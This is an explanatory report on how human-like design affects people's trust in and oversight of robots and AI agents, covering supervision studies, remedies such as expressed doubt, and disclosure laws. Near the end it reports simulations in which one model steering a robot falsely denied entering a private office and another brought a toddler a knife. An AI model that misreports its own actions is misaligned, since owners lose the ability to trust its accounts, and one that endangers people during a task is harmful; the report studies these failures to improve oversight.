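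Conversation can also distract users from watching what a robot is doing, because they may be thinking of a polite reply. *See You Later, Alligator* (2025) describes people working with a language-model robot that made small talk. Some felt obliged to answer it, and one who had a ten-turn conversation with it described feeling guilty.

People seem to notice a stopped robot more easily than one that is smoothly doing the wrong thing. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people experienced in remote robot control supervised a simulated robot and tended to step in when its progress stalled. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), users of web-browsing agents likewise intervened when an agent got stuck or repeated itself, but also when it made a mistake or went against their preferences.

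In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated robot as it explored tunnels. At one junction, the robot chose a long route it had already explored over a short one it had not. It did not obviously stall, and only a few people recognised and corrected the error. A robot that confidently carries a suitcase to platform 14 by mistake would be similarly hard to catch. Human-like manners could even disguise a stall, for instance if the robot said "let me think" whenever it got stuck.

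People may suspect an error and go along with it anyway. *Who Should I Believe?* (Wang, Calvo-Barajas et al., 2025) showed 176 people a video of a home healthcare robot with a human-like face. The robot told its user to take some medication at 4 pm, but the user remembered the time as 5 pm. Participants imagined being the user, and among those who chose one of the two times, 68% chose the robot's.

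Of the people who thought the user had misremembered, 87% followed the robot. So did 16 of the 35 who blamed the robot and 12 of the 35 who thought someone else had changed its information. Many people were therefore willing to take medication based on information from a robot that they thought was probably mistaken. This was not necessarily overreliance, because the video did not establish which time was right.

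The researchers also varied the robot's manner. In half of the videos, it greeted the user, recalled earlier conversations, showed empathy and gestured. Calculated from the published counts, 74% followed the sociable robot and 62% followed the plainer one. The difference was not statistically significant, but a large effect remains possible, since the plausible range for the sociable robot runs from about 3 points lower than the plainer one to 26 points higher. Both versions had the same face, so the comparison does not measure the effect of having one.

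People may also be more forgiving of a robot than of a plainer device. Andriella and colleagues cite an experiment in which, after a failure, people were more willing to keep using a robot than a smart speaker.

A person can intervene too late or make things worse. An agent that works through many steps without asking may return control only after it has, for example, cancelled a booking. In the *Q-OIL* experiment, human corrections were better than the robot's own action in only 51.8% to 69.9% of cases. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) warns that a robot that accepts every correction may replace one planning error with another, although the paper's experiments used simulated users.

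### Correcting a robot arm by hand

The most direct measurement of missed errors comes from a study of a robot arm without a face or voice. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise the arm as it tried 64 times to put coloured shapes into matching holes. When people thought it was going wrong, they took hold of the arm and guided it. Without help, the arm would fail 75% of the time for half of the participants and 25% of the time for the rest.

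| | Poor robot | Good robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people needlessly corrected | 2.0% | 9.8% |

The researchers had predicted that people would trust the good robot more and let more of its failures through, but the opposite happened. They suggest that people held the good robot to a higher standard and stepped in at the first sign of trouble. Tiredness may also have contributed, because each person had to correct the poor robot 48 times and the good one only 16.

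This is evidence that people do not always become less watchful when they expect more of a machine. If a humanoid body raises expectations, people might correct the robot sooner. However, participants learned how good the arm was by watching it work, whereas a face can raise expectations before the robot has done anything. Participants also had no other task, could see each error as it happened, and expected extra pay for every success, so a passenger looking for her train would probably miss more errors than they did.

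### Why fluent speech is poor evidence of physical skill

A robot may be able to explain how to load a dishwasher without being able to load one, because its speech and movements can come from separate software, whereas a person who can explain the task can usually do it.

In Botson, the humanoid in the crossword experiment, GPT-4o writes a reply of about 30 words and adds a letter for one of five moods or actions, such as happy, serious or dance. A small controller then plays the matching gesture, with slight random changes. Botson can discuss how to fold a shirt, but its body can only make these gestures. In Hriscu and colleagues' robot, the language model could start a movement, but separate programs handled navigation and tracked people.

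The two skills also require different training data. A model can learn from text how people describe picking up a wine glass, but text contains little about how hard each finger should press at each moment. Better hands alone do not solve this problem. NEO's hands can sense touch and control their force, but *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) reports that the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

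People may take good conversation as a sign of general ability. One participant in *See You Later, Alligator* told the robot about some misplaced holiday photos, and it replied that memories were what counted. The participant called the reply "really intelligent". It was kind, but it didn't show whether the robot could find the photos or carry a photo album safely.

Untrained people find a robot's physical skill hard to predict, even when it has no face or voice to mislead them. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected real test results from robots that turn instructions and camera images into movements. The robots attempted 16 tasks, such as moving a carrot from a sink to a plate, and succeeded about 66% of the time on average. The researchers analysed responses from 101 people, who saw a picture of the robot before each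 attempt, sometimes with information about its performance, and then watched a video of the attempt.

When people saw an estimate of the robot's success rate, they predicted the outcome correctly 61.9% of the time. Someone who predicted success every time would have been right about 66% of the time. This comparison is slightly unfair to the participants, because the researchers did not ask for a yes-or-no prediction and counted neutral answers as predictions of failure. People were also overconfident. When they reported the highest confidence that the robot would succeed, its estimated success rate averaged about 76%.

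Fluent speech could also make people overestimate how well a model can see. A model that misreads "14" as "4" on a platform sign can still give a fluent explanation of where it is going.

People may also assume that a robot with eyes can see well. None of the experiments described here tested this, but it is plausible because people infer particular abilities from particular features. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) provides further evidence that appearance affects what people think a robot can perceive and understand. If so, drawn-on eyes would increase people's trust in a robot's vision without improving that vision.

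### How many errors might get through

An invented example shows how much human likeness could matter. If an agent takes 1,000 actions, 50 of them wrong, and its users accept 60% of the wrong ones, 30 errors get through. The other rows add to that 60% the gaps between more and less human-like machines found in the drone experiment (2.8 percentage points) and the virtual-reality evacuation (20 points).

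| Version of the agent | Wrong actions accepted | Errors that get through | Errors that users stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| Human-like, with the drone gap | 62.8% | 31.4 | 18.6 |
| Human-like, with the evacuation gap | 80% | 40 | 10 |

With the smaller gap, users miss between one and two more errors per 1,000 actions when the agent is human-like than when it is plain. With the larger gap, they miss ten more, and stop only half as many as they would with the plain agent. In both cases, they would also have missed most of the errors with the plain agent that they miss with the human-like one.

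Neither gap necessarily applies to a household or station robot. The drone operators had no way to check their answers. The 2.8-point gap covers all disagreements, including those where the machine was right, and it reflects interactive speech as well as a body.

In the evacuation, people made one urgent decision while frightened. Someone supervising a robot at home has more time, makes many decisions and can learn from earlier mistakes. In both experiments, the machine also told people what to do, whereas a supervisor often has to notice an error that nobody has pointed out.

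The result also depends on how many errors people miss to begin with. People supervising the robot arm missed about 3% to 11% of failures, far less than the 60% in this example. If users of the plain agent accepted only 10% of its wrong actions, five errors would get through. Adding 20 percentage points would triple that to 15, while applying the evacuation's odds ratio of 2.3 would roughly double it to ten. The experiments do not show which calculation is more appropriate.

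### Ways a body could improve oversight

A body can make an agent's intentions easier to see. A passenger can see a robot turn towards the wrong platform before it gets there, whereas software without a body might show nothing until it has finished a task. Mazzola and colleagues argue that bodily cues can explain a robot's behaviour more clearly than words alone, and that humanoids are often easier to understand than other robots. People already know what it means when someone looks at a cup and reaches for it.

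A robot's cues help users only if they match what it is going to do. Pagliarani and colleagues note that a humanoid may look towards one person while reaching towards another. They also distinguish between legible motion, which reveals the robot's goal early, and predictable motion, which is what people expect once they know the goal. An arm might swing wide to show which of two cups it is heading for, but this could look odd to someone who already knows which cup it is.

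The robot-arm experiment tested whether legible motion helps people catch failures. Some participants saw exaggerated movements that revealed the arm's target early, while others saw direct or misleading ones. Wang and colleagues found no significant effect on how accurately people intervened. Each version of the experiment had only ten participants, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

People may also watch a robot more closely than software, because it can break things. Sheidlower and colleagues asked 14 passers-by to watch a real robot arm put cans of soup on a shelf. Their concerns about failure were more personal than those of people who had watched videos online, and one worried about a can falling on their own tiled floor. By contrast, *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* identifies a "hands-off" pattern among people using agents that browse the web. Closer attention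 to a robot could outweigh some extra trust in it, but this would be an effect of its physical presence, so a robot that looks nothing like a person might produce it too.

Finally, greater reliance can improve results when the agent is usually right. In the example above, 950 of the 1,000 actions are correct. Suppose users needlessly stop 10% of those when the agent is plain, but only 6% when it looks human. The human-like agent then completes 38 more correct actions. Even with the larger gap, which lets ten more errors through, it would do better overall unless an error did more than 3.8 times as much harm as a needless interruption. Sending a suitcase to the wrong platform might do less harm than that, but giving someone the wrong medicine would do far more.

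### Trained and untrained supervisors

Jiang and colleagues' tunnel experiment gives the clearest comparison of people with different levels of experience. The 27 supervisors were 11 novices, 11 people with some knowledge of robotics and five experienced operators. Each person could intervene once in each of four simulated missions by marking a point for the robot to go to. The researchers then ran the simulation forward and measured how much of the tunnels the robot explored.

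Novices stepped in earlier than the other groups, usually because the robot had stopped or was close to a wall. Experienced operators gave it more time to recover on its own. They also directed it away from where it had got stuck, while novices sometimes sent it back into a narrow tunnel. The robot explored significantly more after help from the two more knowledgeable groups, but novices did no better than the robot would have done alone.

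The novices were nevertheless as confident in their interventions as the experts. Their average confidence rating was 7.0 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for the experts and 4.2 for the middle group. These ratings come from only 19 people, including seven novices, but they suggest that untrained users may not realise how little their supervision achieves.

People who know how a robot works are also better at helping it when it asks, even if the request is clearly worded. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026), experts and novices responded to requests for help written by language models. Experts succeeded more often in every task, by 11.4 to 21.4 percentage points. The gap was largest for retrieving an object, which experts managed 62.9% of the time and novices 41.4%.

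These comparisons do not prove that a training course would close the gap, because the experts had chosen to work with robots and some had used the tunnel simulator for years. Practice helped in the robot-arm experiment, where people missed fewer failures in the second half than in the first. But general familiarity may not be enough. In *The Decision to Verify*, people who were more used to chatbots were less accurate when the chatbot was wrong.

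Even the novices in these experiments had more preparation than the passenger. Jiang and colleagues gave theirs a video, a practice session and a quiz with feedback. The robot-arm participants saw an example of a failure and how to correct it. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), people completed a training session with a four-legged robot before supervising it and checking its labels for objects at the same time. People who buy a home robot or meet one at a station may get no instruction, so the experiments probably underestimate how many errors these people would miss.

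Training might also weaken the influence of a robot's appearance. A supervisor who knows that the eyes are decorative and that the camera reads signs poorly has less reason to expect the robot to see well. Researchers could test this by training half of the participants and giving half of each group a human-like robot. If appearance mattered less to the trained participants, that would suggest people rely on it mainly when they know little else about the machine.

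Most participants in Jiang and colleagues' study, especially the novices, preferred the robot to ask when it needed help. That would spare them from watching it constantly, but a robot can ask for help only with problems it detects. If it misreads the platform number and does not notice, it will deliver the suitcase to the wrong platform without asking.

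## Ways to bring trust back in line with ability

If passengers trust a station robot too much, the railway company can make it look less human, have it tell them when it may be wrong, or teach them what kinds of mistakes it makes. Any of these might make passengers more cautious without making them better at catching errors. A remedy improves their judgement only if it reduces their acceptance of wrong advice more than their acceptance of right advice, and few researchers have tested this.

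### Less human-like design

Colin Holbrook, who led the drone experiments, recommends that designers avoid making robots too human-like in some settings. He told UC Merced that almost all research aims to make people trust robots more, even though people may already trust them too much.

His virtual-reality evacuation supports the recommendation, since 49% of people followed the less human-like robot towards danger, compared with 69% for the humanoid. But the robots gave bad directions in the emergency, so the result does not show how many people would have followed good ones.

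Suppose 1,000 people meet each evacuation robot, both robots are right nine times in ten, and people follow each one at those same rates whether it is right or wrong. The humanoid leads 621 people to safety and 69 into danger, while the plainer robot leads 441 to safety and 49 into danger. The plainer design saves more lives only if people who ignore the robot find their own way out more than nine times in ten.

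A less human-like design lowers trust, which helps when people would do better without the machine. In the virtual buildings, everyone whose robot shut down reached safety or hid, so the plainer robot was better than the humanoid, and having no robot was better still. The humanoid might save more people in a building full of smoke with no visible exit.

Reducing human-like features may also make a product less pleasant to use. Díaz and colleagues explain that developers add these features because they believe users prefer systems that communicate as people do. One technology worker in their focus groups said that people become more comfortable with AI as it becomes "more human and more tangible and relatable".

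Another worker's company had found that users cared more about human-like input than human-like output. This suggests a compromise, where passengers could ask questions in ordinary speech and read plain answers on a screen. This would keep much of the convenience without giving the system a confident voice or a likeable face.

A plainer robot might also lose less trust after a mistake, although the experiment with Pepper supports this only weakly.

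### Warnings that the machine can be wrong

The simplest remedy is to tell people that the machine makes mistakes. The robot in the drone experiments gave this warning, and the one in the virtual-reality evacuation told people about its navigation errors, but most people still deferred to the robots.

These results show that a warning is not enough, but it may still have some effect. The researchers did not compare people who heard the warning with people who did not, and even more people might have followed without it.

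Such warnings are vague. "I can make mistakes" is true of a machine that is wrong once in 1,000 answers and of one that is wrong half the time. It also applies equally to every answer, so it gives people no reason to reject one and accept another.

Knowing a system's exact accuracy would help users calibrate their trust, but they still could not tell which answers were wrong. If a passenger knows that the ticket model is right 80% of the time and her own guesses are right 60% of the time, she does best to accept all its answers unless she can check them.

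Knowing the chance of error helps a user decide whether to check an answer. If a wrong answer could lead to a £100 fine, a one-in-five chance of error costs her £20 on average, so it is worth spending two minutes checking the printed rules. If the chance of error is one in 1,000, the average cost is only 10p.

### Doubt about particular answers

A system can instead express doubt only about the answers most likely to be wrong. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, in which 404 people answered medical questions with or without help from a fictitious AI search engine.

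When an AI system expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), people had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often. They also gave more correct answers, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some.

Impersonal wording ("It's not clear, but...") had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. "I'm not sure" sounds more human, so a human-like manner can help people catch errors when it conveys information about the answer.

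Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers when they saw the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to reflect each model's internal confidence, people estimated its accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

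The benefit depends on whether the model expresses doubt mainly about its wrong answers. In this invented example, the ticket model gives 100 answers, gets 80 right, and expresses doubt about 30 of the 100.

| | Doubt tracks errors | Doubt is random |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers given with doubt | 16 | 24 |
| Wrong answers given with doubt | 14 | 6 |
| Accuracy of answers given without doubt | 91% | 80% |

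If passengers check every answer that expresses doubt, they make 30 checks in both cases. They catch 14 errors when the doubt is informative and only 6 when it is random. A company that added "I'm not sure" to random answers would lower trust and waste passengers' time.

A system can also express doubt through its tone of voice. In the ship-identification experiment by Carter and colleagues, a doubtful tone improved calibration, while a humanoid appearance did not.

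A robot may be unable to signal doubt if it has misunderstood its surroundings. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday situations. The models were nearly always safe and honest when responding to written descriptions of the situations, but often failed to understand what was around them when controlling a simulated robot. One model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

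The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the results don't estimate how often a household robot would fail in these ways. They do show a problem for any remedy that relies on the machine's own judgement, because a robot that has not noticed the toddler has no basis for sounding unsure about fetching the knife.

### Explanations

Explanations often make people trust a machine's advice more, whether or not the reasons given are good, even though seeing the reasons should help people judge the advice.

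In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations During Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Wagner and colleagues (2020) simulated an evacuation where a robot and a crowd went different ways. They report that people were more likely to follow the robot when it gave an explanation, even if the explanation was uninformative and so provided no better basis for relying on the robot.

Ye and Robert (2026) studied how fairness affects trust in security robots in *Trusting Security Robotic Authority*. Clear explanations and consistent enforcement increased people's trust, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robots are enforcing rules. How they treat people matters* (2026).

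Consistency is some evidence of reliability, since a robot that stops one passenger and lets through another with the same ticket must be wrong about one of them. But a robot can apply the wrong rule to everyone and explain it clearly, and higher trust would then make people less likely to object.

ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reports that, in research at University College Dublin, explaining how the AI reached its decisions made people trust court rulings more and feel less inclined to appeal against unfavourable ones. Fewer appeals would save time when the rulings are right, but could leave wrong rulings uncorrected.

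Mazzola and colleagues argue that robots should explain themselves to earn "justified trust", meaning trust that matches what the robots can do. They also warn that a language model's explanation may contain invented facts or fail to reflect how the system reached its decision. In simulations by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, a robot run by the model Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs, despite knowing or suspecting that it had, which would have misled an owner who relied on its account.

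Explanations are more useful when people can check them. A passenger who is told "Your ticket is valid because the restriction ends at 9.30 and your train leaves at 9.45" can compare both times with the timetable, but she has nothing to check if she is told only "I have analysed your journey and your ticket is valid". This fits the earlier finding that clickable sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone increased it.

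Mazzola and colleagues add that long spoken explanations interrupt what people are doing, and that ordinary users need simpler ones than developers do.

### Visible signs of a fault

People may react more strongly to a fault they can see than to a warning. In the Georgia Tech experiments, some people chose not to follow the robot, but only when it made errors during the emergency itself. GTRI quotes Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, who thought people believed that robots "would never make mistakes or have any kind of fault".

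Earlier errors may matter less than current ones because a robot that got lost ten minutes ago could have recovered, while one pointing at a blocked room is wrong now. A fault signal should therefore appear when the fault is affecting the robot's advice.

A warning also needs a clear meaning. The corridor robot's red lights, for example, may have made it look more official. A passenger could easily mistake a red warning light on an evacuation robot for part of its emergency equipment.

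Switching off is the clearest signal a robot can give that people should not rely on it. The shutdown in the virtual-reality study suggests that a robot should stop guiding people when it detects that it is lost, at least where they can find an exit without it. The shutdown did not test whether people's trust matched the robot's ability, because a robot that has shut down gives no advice to accept or reject.

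False alarms make fault warnings less useful. Suppose a robot takes 1,000 actions, 50 of them wrong, and its fault detector flags 40 of the wrong ones. If the detector also flags 10% of the 950 correct actions, it produces 95 false alarms. Only 40 of its 135 warnings, or about 30%, are correct. People who check several warnings and find nothing wrong may start to ignore later ones.

### Practice with failures

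People can also learn how a machine fails before they depend on it. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some of them experienced the aid's rare failures during training.

People who received the training later checked more of the information needed to verify the aid's diagnoses. This is better evidence than a fall in stated trust, because checking lets people separate right advice from wrong. However, the training did not remove the problem completely, and the sample was small. The aid also had no human-like features, so the experiment does not show whether such training would weaken the influence of a face or body.

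Díaz and colleagues' interviews with technology workers offer some informal support. Engineers who had evaluated models' errors were more hesitant to trust the models than they thought other people were. One still used programmers' question-and-answer websites for almost all of his error tracking.

Similar training is under way for emergency workers. Kennesaw State University's *New research examines trust in AI as first responders train* (2026) describes a study by Hansol Rheem of how people train and perform alongside a robot in a simulated disaster. Such training is practical for professionals who use the same machine repeatedly. A railway company cannot ask every passenger to take a course before buying a ticket, but people could practise with a home robot on tasks where mistakes do no harm.

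### What technology workers know about the problem

Companies can use these remedies only if their staff recognise misplaced trust as a problem. In a study published in December 2025, Díaz and colleagues ran seven two-hour focus groups with 30 American technology workers, including engineers, product managers, designers, policy analysts and writers. The discussions took place in late 2023, so the workers were thinking mainly of text chatbots.

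The workers saw six hazards: misplaced trust, extra work, convincing fake content, worse experiences for users, differences in people's knowledge of AI, and the replacement of workers. A content manager said that a chatbot "just answers like a person", which made errors harder to detect. She gave the example of a suggested article on cleaning a microwave's filter, which sounded sensible even though the filters have to be replaced.

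The engineers had little usable guidance. One asked how anyone could write guidelines for human-like AI without defining what it is to be human. Another pointed out that guidelines for one version of a model might not apply to the next.

Workers in different jobs also noticed different hazards. Policy analysts made 27 of the 35 comments about fraud and abuse, while engineers tended to treat human likeness as part of a model's quality. Díaz and colleagues point out that engineers usually design the tests of AI systems, so the tests may leave out hazards that are more obvious to people in other jobs.

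The researchers recommend that companies examine specific features instead of trying to reduce anthropomorphism, which designers cannot directly control. A company could, for example, test how a voice's pitch affects trust and then decide whether to change the pitch. The study shows what workers worried about, but the researchers did not test whether this approach would help users.

Only four of the 30 workers trained models, and five worked for organisations with their own generative AI products, so the study is a better guide to the industry as a whole than to the companies that build the leading models.

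### Laws that require disclosure

Lawmakers have mostly responded to human-like AI by making companies disclose that it is AI. The broadest such rule is Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act. Under this article, companies that provide an AI system meant to interact directly with people must design it so that people know they are dealing with AI.

This duty took effect on 2 August 2026. An amending law published in July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) postponed some of the Act's other deadlines but not this one, according to COBALT. Feleppa's *AI Act, scattano gli obblighi di trasparenza* (2026) reports fines of up to €15 million for breaches.

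Article 50 also covers some features of avatars and robots:

- Systems that generate synthetic speech, images, video or text must mark their output in a form that software can detect. Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply.
- Organisations that use emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it, with exceptions for some police uses, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). This could apply to a robot that reads passengers' faces.
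- Reed Smith notes that the article also covers deepfakes, which could include a realistic digital copy of a celebrity.

A company need not tell people that they are dealing with AI if this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. This exception to the main duty probably covers many humanoid robots, because anyone can see that they are machines.

China and several US states have focused on AI companions, chatbots that form a continuing emotional relationship with the user. The table compares their disclosure rules with the EU's. The Chinese requirements come from the draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025.

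| Rule | Systems covered | What the company must tell people |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI that interacts directly with people | That it is AI, by the first interaction, unless this is obvious |
| China's draft measures | Services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally | That it is AI, with reminders at first use, at a new login and when the user seems dependent; also to take a break after two hours |
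| California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026 | Companion chatbots | That it is AI, if a reasonable person could think it was human; known minors also get a reminder every three hours |
| New York's companion law, in force since November 2025 | AI companions | That it is not human, at the start and every three hours in a long conversation |

These companion rules deal mainly with emotional dependence and self-harm. California and New York, for example, also require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Both states' laws exclude ordinary customer-service bots, so neither would cover the railway's ticket assistant.

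### Safety standards for humanoid robots

Safety standards for robots deal mainly with physical injury. ISO 13482, an international standard for personal care robots, covers hazards such as collisions and unstable movement. Cutting the power in an emergency makes an ordinary industrial arm safe, but many humanoids have to keep balancing and can fall on someone if they lose power. The International Organization for Standardization began work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright.

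A robot could meet a physical safety standard and still lead people to overestimate its judgement. For example, a passenger might follow a station robot's advice about platforms without questioning it, even if the standard ensures that the robot won't fall on her.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, comes closer to addressing the problem of trust. For machines whose behaviour changes as they learn, it requires manufacturers, where relevant, to make the machine communicate what it is going to do and why, in a way operators can understand. This could help people intervene in time. But the regulation also gives facial expressions and gestures as examples of how a machine may respond to people, and does not require manufacturers to test whether these raise trust too much.

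### Whether it helps to know that something is a machine

Disclosure helps when people could mistake a chatbot for a human clerk, but it gives them no information about how competent the machine is. The drone operators and the people in the evacuation experiments all knew they were dealing with a robot, and many still followed its bad advice.

Learning that a system is AI could raise or lower people's trust in it, regardless of how accurate it is. In the *CompanionSim* experiment, people trusted a chatbot's ability less when it pointed out that it was an AI. Other people may assume that a machine is objective and trust it more.

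Explaining how AI works may help a little more than the label alone. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, people who watched the video presenting language models as machines were slightly more careful with self-contradictory answers, but still accepted more than half of them.

Even knowing which model controls a robot could mislead people. Someone who has found Claude careful and honest in written conversations may expect the same from a robot that runs on it. But simulations by Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that a model can behave much less safely in a body than in text.

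A more useful notice would give the assistant's accuracy for each type of question: "This assistant is right about ordinary tickets 95 times in 100, and about group discounts 50 times in 100." A passenger who read it would know when to check. The AI Act already requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk to state the systems' accuracy and to make it possible for human supervisors to stay alert to over-reliance. But a robot that only answers questions about fares would probably not be high-risk. The accuracy figures also go to the organisation that uses the system, so passengers would see them only if the railway company chose to pass them on.
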